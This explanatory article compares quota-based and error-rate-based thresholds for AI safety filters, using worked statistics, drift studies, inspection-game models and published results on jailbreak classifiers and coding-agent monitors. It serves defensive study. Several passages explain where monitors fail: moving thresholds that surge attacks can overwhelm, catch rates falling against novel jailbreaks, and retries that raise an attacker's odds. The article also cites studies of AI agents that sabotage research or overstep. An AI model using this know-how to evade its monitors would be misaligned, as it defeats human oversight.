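# Fixed intervention quotas and fixed error rates for AI safety filters

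## What does it mean to set a filter by a quota or by an error rate?

An AI safety filter scores an AI model's inputs or outputs and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. Companies use these filters to stop chatbots from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and to stop agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) from running destructive commands. The filter may block the input or output, send it to a second classifier that uses more compute, or refer it to a person.

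There are two common ways to choose a filter's threshold. A quota fixes how much of all traffic the filter intervenes on, such as one exchange in a thousand or as many cases a day as the reviewers can read. An error-rate target fixes how often the filter is wrong about one kind of traffic. It might allow false alarms on one benign exchange in a thousand, or misses on one harmful exchange in ten. A quota of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% lead to different thresholds, and they respond differently when traffic changes.

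### Scores, thresholds and outcomes

A score is a number that is higher when the filter judges an item more likely to be harmful. OpenAI's moderation service lets developers check text and images, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, along with a true-or-false flag. Its guide advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block, so developers choose the threshold themselves. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), the filter is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the language model it guards. The paper's formula sets the decision to 1 if the probe's score exceeds a threshold τ, and to 0 otherwise.

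Each decision has one of four outcomes. The filter flags a harmful item (a catch) or passes it (a miss), and it flags a benign item (a false alarm) or correctly lets it through. Five quantities summarise the counts, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

- Prevalence, π, is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Another name for it is the base rate.
- The intervention rate, r, is the share of all traffic that the filter flags.
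- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of benign items that the filter flags.
- The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful items that the filter passes. The catch rate is 1 − m.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

Two identities tie them together. Harmful items make up a share π of traffic and the filter flags 1 − m of them, so they contribute π(1 − m) to the intervention rate. Benign items make up the remaining 1 − π and contribute (1 − π)f. Therefore

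r = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

and precision, being the harmful part of that sum, is

precision = π(1 − m) / r.

Suppose a filter sees 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, so π is 0.1%. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign exchanges and 3 for harmful ones. Real scores are messier, but the important feature is that the two distributions overlap, so some harmful exchanges score low and a few benign ones score high. At a threshold of 3.09, the filter flags 0.1% of the 999,000 benign exchanges, or about 1,000 false alarms, and 46.4% of the harmful ones, or about 464 catches. The intervention rate is then about 0.146%. Precision is about 32%, so roughly two flags in three are false alarms even though the filter flags only one benign exchange in a thousand.

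With a weaker detector, a much larger share of the flags are false. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors stated how confident they were that a research assignment contained sabotage. With the threshold set at 50% confidence, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones, so about 64% of the flags were correct. The paper then applies the same catch and false-alarm rates to a prevalence of 1%. Precision drops to 1.6%, with about 55 true flags and 3,435 false ones in 10,000 assignments. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a forecast, because auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might judge differently.

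### One curve, several rules

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. As Provost and Fawcett explain in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a filter at the bottom left corner never raises an alarm, one at the top right always does, and one at the top left is perfect. A filter that guesses at random falls on the diagonal.

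For the running example the curve has a formula. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At threshold t, the false-alarm rate is 1 − Φ(t) and the catch rate is 1 − Φ(t − 3), which gives

catch rate = Φ(3 + Φ⁻¹(f)).

A higher score is always stronger evidence of harm here, so by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other way of using the same score can do better than this curve. Every rule for setting the threshold just selects a point on the curve, without making the filter better at telling harmful from benign. The table shows the points selected by four rules.

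| Rule | Threshold | False alarms a day | Harmful exchanges caught | Intervention rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% | 3.09 | 1,000 | 464 | 0.146% | 32% |
| Quota of 0.1% (1,000 interventions a day) | 3.24 | 595 | 405 | 0.100% | 40% |
| Miss rate of 10% | 1.72 | 42,800 | 900 | 4.37% | 2% |
| Fewest errors in total | 3.80 | 72 | 211 | 0.028% | 75% |

The first two rows both use a rate of 0.1%, but the quota catches 59 fewer harmful exchanges a day because catches use up part of a quota, while only false alarms count toward a false-alarm target. Subtracting f from the first identity gives r − f = π(1 − m − f), so the intervention rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most π. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, it hardly matters which rate an engineer specifies when the filter flags 5% of traffic, but it matters a good deal when the filter flags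 0.1%.

On the ROC plot, a cap on false alarms is a vertical line, a cap on misses is a horizontal line, and a quota is a slanted line. Provost and Fawcett derive the slanted line for a workforce that can process K cases. If there are P harmful and N benign items, the catch rate times P plus the false-alarm rate times N must not exceed K. The line's slope depends on the mix of traffic, and its position also depends on the volume. Suppose traffic in the running example doubled to 2,000,000 exchanges with the same mix. The threshold for a false-alarm target of 0.1% would stay at 3.09, but the threshold for a limit of 1,000 interventions a day would rise from 3.24 to about 3.5, and the catch rate under that limit would fall from about 40% to 30%.

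The last row of the table shows why people use quotas and error rates instead of simply minimising total errors. The total error rate is πm + (1 − π)f, so when π is tiny, almost all the weight falls on the benign items. Here, a filter that never intervenes makes 1,000 errors a day and is 99.9% accurate, while the filter at threshold 3.09 makes about 1,536 errors and therefore scores worse than having no filter. Provost and Fawcett warn of the same problem, using the same 999-to-1 ratio. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) compares minimising total error with minimising expected cost and capping one error rate. All three amount to different cut-offs on the estimated probability that an item belongs to a class. Minimising total error puts the cut-off at one half, and minimising expected cost puts it at a ratio of the two error costs. With a cap on one error rate, the right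 cut-off depends on how the scores are distributed, so an engineer has to estimate it from data.

The rule for setting the threshold can change which of two filters is better. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) compares two models by their expected loss, averaged over a range of relative costs for the two kinds of error. With the threshold fixed at a score of 0.5, model A had an expected loss of 0.510 and model B 0.375. When the threshold was adjusted so that the share of items flagged tracked the relative costs, A's loss was 0.188 and B's was 0.248. So a benchmark that ranks filters without specifying how their thresholds will be set may rank the wrong one first.

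Error rates also have to be measured at the threshold the filter will use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examined text-similarity guardrails for AI agents and found that the public code estimated some error rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve. For one simple classifier, the reported false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, but direct counting gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-alarm rate in 19 of 21 configurations. The mistake did not affect the area under the curve, a popular summary of how well scores rank harmful items above benign ones, so a reader who looked only at that summary would have missed it.

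### Frozen and moving thresholds

Much of the confusion about quotas comes from using the same word for two procedures. In the first, an engineer finds the threshold that flags 0.1% of a reference set of traffic and then leaves it unchanged. This is called a frozen threshold. In the second, called a moving threshold, the engineer keeps adjusting the threshold so that the filter continues to flag 0.1% of incoming traffic.

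*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a quota to choose frozen thresholds for filters that guard Anthropic's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards. Each threshold was set so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, two of these filters refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Nothing corrected these rates towards 0.1%, because a frozen threshold fixes only the score at which a filter refuses.

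A fixed threshold keeps the false-positive and false-negative rates constant, provided that the score distributions for benign and harmful items each stay the same. The intervention rate still changes with the mix of traffic. So a quota used only once, to calibrate the threshold, behaves after deployment like an error-rate target. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on the same family of filters, the team chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than 0.5% to the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations, with further caps on other data. The 2026 paper refers instead to a refusal rate on WildChat. If nearly all of those conversations are benign, the two papers are measuring almost the same thing.

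A moving threshold instead holds the intervention rate fixed and lets the error rates drift. The operator sorts the items by score and cuts the list at the rank that gives the desired share, a practice that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say is often called "screening". A live filter cannot wait until the end of the day to sort, so it would have to estimate the cut from recent traffic. Either method needs only scores, so nobody has to label the items. Measuring a false-alarm rate takes items labelled benign, and measuring a miss rate takes items labelled harmful, which are much harder to find when harm is rare. Needing no labels is a real advantage of quotas, and probably part of their appeal. An operator can tell from the logs at once whether the filter is keeping to its quota, but not what it missed.

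Anyone who freezes a threshold also assumes that the scores will keep their meaning. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on its scores. After an upgrade, the same threshold of 0.8 may produce different rates of false alarms and missed violations.

### What the intervention costs

Whether 0.1% or 5% is a sensible rate depends on what happens to a flagged item. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter on a coding agent's actions that has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. When the filter blocks a harmless command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another route, so the false alarm typically leads to just one retry. If each false alarm ended the session instead, about 33% of sessions with 100 checked actions would be cut short, assuming independent errors.

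Filters can tolerate many more wrong escalations than wrong blocks, because a wrong escalation only uses extra computing. The first of the coding filter's two stages flags 8.5% of benign actions, but a flag only sends the action on for slower reasoning. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system refuses 0.05%, or about 110 escalations for every refusal. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on one score. Items below the lower threshold pass, items above the upper one count as harmful, and only those in between go to a large language model. When the second stage can only clear flags and never add them, the full system can miss more harmful cases than the first stage alone. On 52 real cases in which the coding agent had overstepped, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full pipeline missed 17%.

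The best reason to prefer a quota for some filters and an error-rate target for others is that correct referrals take up a reviewer's time just as wrong ones do. Among blocked requests, only the false alarms are a drawback, because blocking harmful requests is the filter's purpose, so it is natural to limit the false-alarm rate. But a person has to read every referred case, and a more expensive classifier has to process every escalated one, whether or not it is harmful, so for these filters it is natural to limit the intervention rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) notes that permission prompts had left developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The filter now makes most of them, and the product returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

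In robotics, the type of intervention can decide whether a filter is worth having. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that watch a robot for signs of failure, stop it and start the task again. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes time on a reset and a fresh attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is the odds of failure, π/(1 − π), where π is the probability that an attempt fails, times the time saved per failure, divided by the time lost per needless reset. In the paper's main simulations, even an ideal detector that spotted every failure instantly would break even with false alarms on only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. One of the real monitors, tuned to a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, lost more time than it saved.

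## What does each rule assume about how common harm is?

The running example has so far assumed 1,000 harmful exchanges in a million, but that rate can change. A new jailbreak may spread and multiply harmful attempts within days, or a popular new feature may bring in a lot of harmless traffic. The table shows what happens under each rule when harm becomes ten times rarer or ten times more common, with traffic held at 1,000,000 exchanges a day. The frozen threshold stays at 3.09, which gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The moving threshold keeps to a quota of 1,463 flags a day, the number the frozen threshold produces at the original rate of harm.

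| Harmful exchanges a day | Rule | Threshold | Flags | Catches | Misses | Catch rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Frozen | 3.09 | 1,046 | 46 | 54 | 46% | 4.4% |
| 100 | Moving | 2.99 | 1,463 | 51 | 49 | 51% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | Both | 3.09 | 1,463 | 464 | 536 | 46% | 32% |
| 10,000 | Frozen | 3.09 | 5,631 | 4,641 | 5,359 | 46% | 82% |
| 10,000 | Moving | 4.06 | 1,463 | 1,439 | 8,561 | 14% | 98% |

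With the threshold frozen, the filter catches 46% of the harm however much there is, but the number of flags almost quadruples in the surge, and people or automated systems have to process the extra ones. The moving threshold avoids this extra work by rising to 4.06, which makes the filter miss about 3,200 more harmful exchanges a day than it would with the frozen threshold. Precision rises to 98%, so an operator who looked only at the flagged exchanges would conclude that the filter had improved.

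A better detector would hardly help. If the quota is Q flags and there are H harmful exchanges, the catch rate cannot exceed Q/H. In the surge that limit is 14.6%, and a perfect filter under the same quota would catch only 24 more exchanges than this one. When there are fewer harmful exchanges than flags, precision cannot exceed H/Q. With 100 harmful exchanges and a quota of 1,463 flags, even a perfect filter would be right at most 6.8% of the time, because the remaining flags would have to go to benign exchanges. An operator could treat the quota as a maximum and let the filter stop early, but would then need another rule to determine where it stops.

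A quota suits only the prevalence of harm it was chosen for. When harm surges, a quota raises the threshold. An operator who wanted the fewest total errors would instead lower it from 3.80 to 3.03, because an item with any given score is now more likely to be harmful.

An error-rate target assumes only that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and needs no estimate of how common harm is. It does not fix the workload, but how much this matters depends on the threshold. At the threshold that misses 10% of harm, the filter already flags about 43,700 exchanges a day, and the same tenfold surge would increase that number by less than a fifth.

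### Why rare harm makes most flags false

The low precision in the table's first two rows follows from Bayes' theorem. In terms of odds,

odds that a flag is correct = π/(1 − π) × (1 − m)/f.

The second factor depends only on the filter and its threshold. For the frozen threshold it is 0.464/0.001, or 464, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 464 at any prevalence. Odds of 1 to 999 rise to a little under one half, which is the 32% probability in the table, and odds of 1 to 9,999 rise to about 1 to 22.

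This problem arose in computer security well before AI filters existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson applied the theorem to software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users that generates 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If the software judges the records in groups of ten, it judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Prevalence is then 0.002%, one-fiftieth of the prevalence in the running example.

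If the software catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day and two real ones, so 66% of alarms are correct. With a catch rate of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, the figure is 58%. If the false-alarm rate rises to one in a thousand, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at best 2% of its alarms are correct. The catch rate has little effect because it applies only to the tiny share of events that are intrusions, while the false-alarm rate applies to nearly all events. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system more than the ability to recognise attacks does.

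Axelsson derived a strict standard: a detector must catch 70% of intrusions and raise false alarms on fewer than one event in 100,000. To meet it in the running example, the average harmful score would have to be 4.8 standard deviations above the average benign score, instead of 3. When Axelsson compared published test results with the standard, several systems had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best entry in a large trial for the US defence research agency DARPA. Axelsson acknowledged that the assumed frequencies were guesses, and the model treats every intrusion as equally easy to detect. But the result does not depend on fine details. Only a very different prevalence would overturn it, and Axelsson remarked that false alarms would not be the most serious problem at a site where intrusions made up 30% of events.

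*ConformalGuard* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a language model that screens email for phishing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the model sends analysts 500 legitimate emails a day. If the true rate turns out to be 1.5%, it sends 750. This half-point error is hard to notice on a balanced test set, where half the emails are phishing, but it increases the analysts' work by 50%.

Axelsson advised judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, not the number of benign events. This is a target for precision, which neither a quota nor an error-rate target holds steady. An operator who does hold precision steady gets very little protection when harm is rare. To keep half the flags correct in the running example, the threshold must be about 3.39 when there are 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, and the filter catches 35% of them. When there are only 100, the threshold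 must rise to 4.25, and the filter catches 11%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and tries to resolve it with policies that include a waiting time before the response.

### When the scores change

So far, only the number of harmful exchanges has changed. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues call this prior probability shift in *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020). They distinguish it from covariate shift, in which some input features become more or less frequent, and from concept drift, in which the same features come to indicate a different class. They add that it can be extremely hard in practice to tell how much each contributes to a classifier's error, so security researchers often call all three concept drift.

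A real surge in harm is unlikely to consist of the same kinds of attempts as before. If attempts multiply because somebody has found a prompt that works, the filter probably scores the new attempts lower than the old ones, which would be part of why the prompt works. The DARPA trial offers some evidence for this, because catch rates fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the systems, while false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the false-alarm rates held steady only because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. For language models, *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), cites work in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose gradually over months as attacks evolved.

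Changes in benign exchanges are just as likely, and they reverse which rule does better. The table below adds three cases to the plain surge in the running example. In the first, the 9,000 additional harmful exchanges have an average score of 2 instead of 3. In the second, benign exchanges score half a standard deviation higher, as they might if users took up a hobby that sounds dangerous. In the third, every score rises by half a standard deviation, as might happen after an update to the model that produces the scores. The moving threshold allows 1,463 flags in every case.

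| What changes | Flags, frozen | Catch rate, frozen | Precision, frozen | Catch rate, moving | Precision, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much harm | 5,631 | 46% | 82% | 14% | 98% |
| Ten times as much harm, the new part scoring lower | 2,694 | 17% | 63% | 11% | 76% |
| Benign scores rise by 0.5 | 5,255 | 46% | 9% | 29% | 20% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 5,450 | 66% | 12% | 46% | 32% |

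When all scores rise together, the moving threshold rises with them and restores the old results exactly, while the frozen threshold sends reviewers about 4,800 false alarms a day. When only benign scores rise, the moving threshold still prevents the surge in false alarms, but it catches less harm because benign and harmful scores now overlap more. When the new harm is harder to recognise, the frozen threshold loses most of its advantage. Its catch rate falls to 17%, and operators could not detect the drop from the filter's settings.

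A plain surge and a uniform rise in scores produce almost the same number of flags, about 5,600 and 5,450, but call for opposite responses. In the surge, 82% of the flags are correct, and the operator should find more reviewers. After the rise in scores, only 12% are correct, and the operator should raise the threshold. The moving threshold cuts the flags back to 1,463 in both cases. An operator could tell the two cases apart by reading a few dozen flags, but a rule that uses only the number of flags can't.

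Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a probe's false-alarm rate shifts when a new release replaces the language model whose activations it reads. They set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then swapped the model without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 pairs of public checkpoints in 18 combinations of pair and dataset. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 combinations and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probes still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before, and the area under the ROC curve never changed by more than 0.0058.

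Eight of the ten doublings came from the first of the study's two phases, which had nine of the 18 combinations. The phases differed both in the kind of update and in how the models read the prompts, so the study can't identify which kinds of update are dangerous. It does show that a check on ranking is the wrong test. Across the probe positions in the first phase, a rule based on the area under the curve detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A check that estimated the new false-alarm rate from stored benign prompts detected 91.8% of them and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the rest. Using only the new mean and standard deviation of benign scores, Shire and Kim could account for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the combinations they had registered in advance, but in only 77.3% of those where the rate had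 moved.

Their remedy falls between a frozen threshold and a quota. After the update, the operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model and picks the threshold that flags 1% of them. This needs no new labels, and in the first phase it brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Shire and Kim also tried a form of quota, in which the new threshold keeps the old one's rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic. They list exposure to changes in prevalence among the weaknesses of repairs that rely on live traffic. Live traffic contains the harm, so more harm pushes the threshold up, as in the first table, while a stored set of benign prompts avoids this problem.

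A fixed error rate also assumes that the stored prompts resemble what benign users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran the detectors on real users' benign prompts from a collection called ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged 23.6% of these using activations from Llama 2, 11.6% with Llama 3, 27.2% with Mistral and 25.2% with Vicuna. A simple linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8%. These errors arose because the calibration prompts weren't real traffic, not because traffic had changed over time. With 200 prompts, the 5% threshold also depends on only the ten highest scores. Calibrating on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but at the resulting stricter threshold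 the detectors mostly missed whole families of attack.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tests text-similarity guardrails and shows that a clean calibration run is weak evidence of how they will perform on new tasks. The chosen threshold raised no alarms on 192 benign replies from each of two models. On 192 replies to legitimate tasks with new templates and source formats, it flagged 7.8% for one model and 35.9% for the other. It had also become so strict that, for the first model, it caught only 1 of the 19 cases it should have, down from 11. A quota would have capped the alarms, but it would not have restored the lost detections.

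Holding the number of interventions steady can also hide an important change. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a model that declines payments it judges fraudulent. After the model is retrained, the bank resets the threshold to keep the overall share of declined payments the same, which the paper calls standard practice. The share was 12.5% before and after, and the average fraud loss per transaction rose only from 0.023 to 0.024, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. Yet the model's reasons for declining individual customers had changed. The simulation is artificial, but the same applies to AI filters. If the operator forces the intervention rate to stay constant, a steady rate is no evidence that the filter still works as it did.

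### A cap on rejections and a floor on quality

Barbero and colleagues tried both kinds of constraint on malware detection, using data that drifted for years. Their system can reject a classifier's verdict that looks unreliable, quarantining the app for an analyst instead of acting on the verdict. Rejection counts as an intervention here, though it is triggered by unfamiliarity rather than a high harm score.

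The system measures how unfamiliar a new app is by comparing it with known apps of the class the classifier assigned it to. It computes the share of those known apps that fit the class no better than the new one. If the classifier labels an app benign and only 1% of known benign apps fit that class as poorly, the label is suspect. Each class has its own threshold, and the system rejects the label when the share falls below it.

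The dataset contained 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The team trained the classifier and set the thresholds on the 2014 apps, then tested month by month on apps from the next four years. Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in under a year. The team measured quality by the F1 score of the verdicts the system kept. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, so it is high only when both are high.

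In the main experiments, the team looked for thresholds that gave the highest F1 while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. That would have meant about 20 rejections a day, while earlier research estimated that an average company can label 80 samples a day. As the malware changed, rejections rose year by year and averaged about 26 a day. With these rejections, two of the system's three versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, and the classifier would have misclassified every app those two versions rejected.

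In an appendix, the team reversed the constraint, minimising rejections while keeping F1 at or above 0.8 on the calibration set. Rejections then stayed below 10% throughout the test, but F1 started near 0.8 and fell. The system still rejected only wrong verdicts, but it let many more wrong ones through.

In both runs, the constraint that the team had set on the calibration data did not hold afterwards, because the thresholds were frozen and neither constraint was guaranteed on new data. Barbero and colleagues say that drift will probably carry a system past its calibration values anyway, so a rough figure is more useful than an exact one. They also want the rejection rate to be free to rise, as long as the rejected verdicts really are bad, because engineers can treat a rising rate as a sign that the classifier is becoming outdated. In a separate test on Windows malware, a burst of unfamiliar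 samples arrived in the sixth month, and the system rejected more of them without making additional errors. A strict quota would have prevented the extra rejections and removed the sign that the classifier was becoming outdated.

The study includes one real quota, as a rival method from earlier research. The method sorts a whole batch of verdicts by how uncertain they are, and the team set it to reject 15% every month. On the Android data, F1 was about the same for the verdicts it kept, the verdicts it rejected and the classifier with no rejection, so it was hardly better than rejecting at random. It would be unfair to blame the quota for this, because the method also used a different classifier and a different measure of uncertainty, and its theory assumes that new data resemble the old. It worked considerably better on PDF malware, which had drifted much less. The comparison suggests that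 controlling the number of interventions achieves little once drift has changed what the scores mean.

In the study, the share of malware that the system quarantined tracked the underlying classifier's decline, while the share of benign apps it quarantined stayed fairly steady. The team took this as evidence that most of the decline came from changes in the malware. For AI filters, the results on model updates and real users' prompts show that benign scores can also shift a lot, so it would be rash to assume the same pattern.

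### When attackers respond to the filter

Prevalence may depend on the filter itself, because people who write malware or jailbreaks choose whether to try and may consider their odds of success. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s as inspection games, first for arms control and later for tax audits, insurance and pollution. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the subject as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party may manipulate the data to conceal what it has done.

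In the simplest version, an attacker gains g from an attempt that the filter misses and loses L from one that it catches. If the catch rate is c, an attempt is worth (1 − c)g − cL on average. This is negative, and a calculating attacker stays away, when

c > g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 4, the filter has to catch more than 20% of attempts for the attacker to lose on average. At the original prevalence, both rules in the running example catch 46%, and the attacker loses an average of 1.32 per attempt. In the tenfold surge, the frozen threshold still catches 46%, but the moving threshold catches 14%, which gives the attacker an average gain of 0.28 per attempt.

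Under the quota, a surge in attempts can sustain itself. The catch rate drops to 20% when there are about 7,000 harmful exchanges a day. Above that number, attackers gain on average from each attempt instead of losing, which draws in more attempts and lowers the catch rate further. No single attacker could cause this, but a crowd could without coordinating, for instance after a rumour that the filter was overwhelmed. A frozen threshold has no such tipping point, because one attacker's odds don't depend on how many others are trying. The gains and losses in this illustration are invented, and no evidence here shows that attackers on AI systems have behaved this way.

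Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that might break an arms treaty, and then adds false alarms. Suppose a false accusation reduces the state's payoff by k and happens with probability f when the state is honest. An honest state then expects to lose kf, so the inspector must catch cheating with a probability above (g + kf)/(g + L). At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the extra term is negligible unless k is enormous, but a filter that often punished innocent users would give them less reason to stay innocent.

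If the inspector can also decide not to inspect, full honesty is no longer an equilibrium. When everyone is honest, inspection produces only false alarms, so the inspector inspects less and cheating becomes worthwhile again. In equilibrium the state cheats some of the time, and it cheats less often when the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate is higher. Avenhaus shows that honesty can be an equilibrium under what the literature calls inspector leadership. The inspector always inspects, chooses the false-alarm probability that makes the state just indifferent between honesty and cheating, and credibly announces that choice.

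That is close to a public error-rate target. It works because the state can calculate its own risk from the announcement. An announced quota would be less useful to attackers, because each one's risk would depend on how many others attacked that day. This seems a modest argument for error-rate targets wherever deterrence matters.

It is less clear how much deterrence matters for chatbots, because deterrence needs a penalty and someone whose prompt is refused may lose only a few seconds. If L were 0.1 instead of 4, the filter would have to catch 91% of attempts to make them unprofitable, and neither rule comes close to that in the running example. Being able to retry also improves an attacker's odds. If the filter catches 46% of attempts and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of three gets through is about 90%. The case for deterrence is stronger if an operator closes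 accounts or reports serious offenders.

Attackers also learn to avoid being caught. Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In that model, a passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. The actual figures roughly met that condition, and at that level fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests one possible explanation: habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time. Deterrence depends on the catch rate that experienced attackers face, which may be far lower than the average on a test set.

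Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared setting the threshold by game theory with the more common approach of decision theory, which treats the probability of attack as given and chooses the cheapest setting. They found that under most circumstances firms had lower costs with game theory, because decision theory often made the system too strict or too lax when attackers adapted. Decision theory did as well or better when the two approaches led to similar enough settings. *Configuration of Detection Software*, a later version that extends the comparison to fraud, tax and auditing, limits that exception to games in which the firm and the attacker move at the same time.

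Both versions acknowledge that game theory requires more information than decision theory. Decision theory requires an estimate of how often attacks occur, while game theory requires knowing what each kind of user could gain or lose, which is much harder to find out. The running example is sensitive to these gains and losses. Lowering the penalty from 4 to 3 reduces the quota's tipping point from about 7,000 harmful exchanges a day to about 5,400. Raising the penalty to 9 increases the tipping point to about 14,500, and the tenfold surge no longer makes attacks worthwhile.

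## How are the filters on deployed AI systems set?

Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of three kinds of filter, and none describes a moving threshold. The developers tuned each filter on test data beforehand. Anthropic set the thresholds for its jailbreak filters so that the filters would refuse a fixed share of reference conversations. Google chose thresholds for its Gemini probes that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. Anthropic's filter for coding agents relies mostly on written instructions to a language model about how cautious to be.

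### Anthropic's quota on reference conversations

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They measured how much production traffic each system refused, and they paid people to try to jailbreak each one. The table shows compute use relative to the previous generation.

| System | Production traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found | Jailbreaks per million queries | Computing cost |
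|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate classifiers for prompts and outputs) | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier (reads prompt and output together) | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade (small exchange classifier, then a larger one) | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final system (probe, then a larger classifier) | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

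The team applied the quota of 0.1% of WildChat to the previous generation, to the exchange classifier and, in the two-stage cascade, to the larger classifier running alone. It then froze the thresholds, so production rates under the same quota still differed by a factor of two. For the final system, the team reports a refusal rate but no rule for setting the threshold. It measured that rate in a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the filter scored live traffic but its decisions did not take effect.

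A refusal rate of 0.05% limits false alarms, since a million exchanges would produce 500 refusals and so at most 500 false alarms. But the operator can infer very little about misses from it. If 100 exchanges were harmful, the filter might have refused all of them or none. If 1,000 were harmful, it must have missed at least half, but the operator doesn't know how many were harmful. In the table, the system that refused the most traffic was also the one people jailbroke most often.

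The team therefore measured robustness separately. Participants looked for a single approach that would get the guarded model to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a serious jailbreak if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. An attempt that got past the filter and produced only one useful answer would not count, so this measure is not a miss rate.

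The small numbers also make the ranking uncertain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions and payments between rounds. The results therefore favour the final system but are not conclusive. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

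About 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming give a closer approximation to a miss rate. With every filter set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. Here the quota serves a different purpose, which is to keep any filter from looking more robust merely because it refuses more. But it equalizes refusals only on average. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did, so a chemist could be much worse off under one filter than under another with the same quota.

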